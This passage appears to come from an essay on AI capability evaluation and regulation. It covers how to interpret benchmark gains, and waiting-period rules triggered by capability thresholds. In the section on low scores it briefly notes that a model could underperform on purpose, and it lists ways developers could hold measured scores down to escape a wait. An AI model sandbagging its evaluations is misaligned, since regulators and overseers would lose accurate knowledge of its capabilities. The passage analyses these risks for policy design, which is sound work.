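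The same gain in ability can raise a score by different amounts depending on where a system starts, so a rise of 12 points on the development test and 5 on the audit does not mean that 5/12 of the improvement is real and the rest is gaming. Under item response theory with equal slopes, the gain in ability that lifts a system from 60 to 72 percent on the development test would lift it from 55 to 68 percent on the audit, so an audit score of 60 is disappointing. If the audit were much harder and the old version had scored 10 percent, the same gain would lift the score only to 16 percent, and a rise of 5 points would be almost exactly the rise expected from the development score.

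Selection probably explains some of the gap. If the team picked this version from twenty equally good ones by its development score, luck added about 2.6 points to that score. The training may also have improved a real skill that the development test covers more heavily, such as work with spreadsheets. To check, the examiner can write a parallel form of the development test and give it to both versions. If the new version gains about 12 points there too, the improvement is probably real but narrow, unless the team practised on lookalike tasks. If it gains only 5, the other 7 points came from luck or familiarity with the old tasks.

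The developer should report the 5-point rise to customers. Even this figure may be too high if both tests use a format the team has practised, so anyone making a large purchase or a safety decision also needs results from outside tasks.

### When a low score pays

Developers have a reason to raise their scores to attract customers, but a law that restricts the most capable models gives them a reason to score lower. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines such a law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he suggests making developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models.

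A regulator would need some way to measure "significantly greater". Suppose the limit is 5 points on a capability index and each model's score has a standard error of 2. The difference between two models then has a standard error of 2.8, so a model that is truly 7 points better has a 24 percent chance of scoring less than 5 points better. A developer can raise that chance by testing an early version, choosing a low effort level or using a plain harness, and a model could also underperform on purpose.

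If the rule compares each model with the one before it, a developer can advance 4 points at a time and never wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) instead compares each model with the last one that completed its wait, so two steps of 4 points would count as 8. A developer that wrongly claims an exemption would pay a penalty. If the regulator catches one false claim in four, the penalty has to be more than four times what the developer gains by skipping the wait.

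A regulator can also make uncertainty count against an exemption, for example by requiring the developer to show with 95 percent confidence that its model is less than 5 points better. If the measured difference is 3 points with a standard error of 2.8, the upper limit is 7.6 and the model has to wait. If better testing reduces the standard error to 1, the upper limit is 4.6 and the model is exempt, so the developer benefits from a more precise test. In advertising, a company should be allowed to claim only the lower limit of its lead. If both figures come from the same test run, a developer that holds its score down to avoid the wait cannot advertise a higher one, though it could still advertise its result on another benchmark.

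Some proposals avoid measurement. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a rule under which developers may use only models above a minimum age for AI research. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton) proposes letting companies use only publicly released models, and estimates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the company's capability index. Age and release dates are much harder to manipulate than a score. But these rules treat a minor update like a major advance, and a minimum age allows a dangerous model as soon as it is old enough.

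A waiting period would slow AI research by an uncertain amount. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every small improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A threshold that let small improvements through without a wait would reduce the delay.

A company can also declare a threshold met before its test results require it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In the report on its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

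*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. That interval is too wide to show whether a threshold of 2 had been crossed. Sarma and colleagues write that companies may hesitate to develop or share measures of how far AI has automated their research, because of competition and possible regulation. A rule that depends on such measures therefore needs an outside examiner with access to unreleased models.

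### Whether the test should steer development at all

ARC Prize wants developers to aim at its tests. It calls itself a "North Star" for artificial general intelligence and describes its first benchmark as a tool for focusing attention on the hardest unsolved problems. Its main example of such a problem is adapting to new tasks. Language models grew much larger between 2020 and 2024, but their scores on the first ARC-AGI puzzles rose only from 0 to 5 percent. ARC Prize argues that the benchmark exposed this weakness when easier tests did not, and then showed o3's improvement.

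Developers will also optimise for some test whether or not a good one exists. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that progress in AI often comes from large experiments and benchmark results rather than from theory. If so, developers without a good test will probably optimise for a worse one, which wastes effort and produces misleading scores.

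The opposing worry is that if a test identifies exactly what AI systems lack, it helps developers supply it, perhaps before anyone knows how to control the result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues more generally that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Lifland goes further and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says that the driver has to stop. He considers Anthropic's voluntary waiting period of 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

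All three are writing about the pace of AI development, not intelligence tests, so their argument applies to a test only if the test speeds up development. There is little evidence of that. OpenAI did train o3 on 75 percent of ARC's public training puzzles, so at least one leading company took the target seriously. But o3 was a general reasoning model with obvious commercial uses, so OpenAI would probably have built something like it without ARC. A test is more likely to speed up work on an ability that developers have neglected, and ARC Prize also thinks tests are most useful for such abilities.

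Slowing down also requires measurement, because Amodei's waiting period would be hard to enforce if nobody could tell a much stronger model from a slightly stronger one. A regulator can measure this without giving developers much to optimise for if it uses an audit test with no practice tasks, reports results once a quarter and withholds scores on individual abilities. ARC Prize does nearly the opposite, with public games, replays and a contest, because it wants to encourage research. The regulator's approach seems safer for a test of how well AI can do AI research. But developers would still know which ability the regulator was measuring, and a company that wanted to improve it could build its own test.
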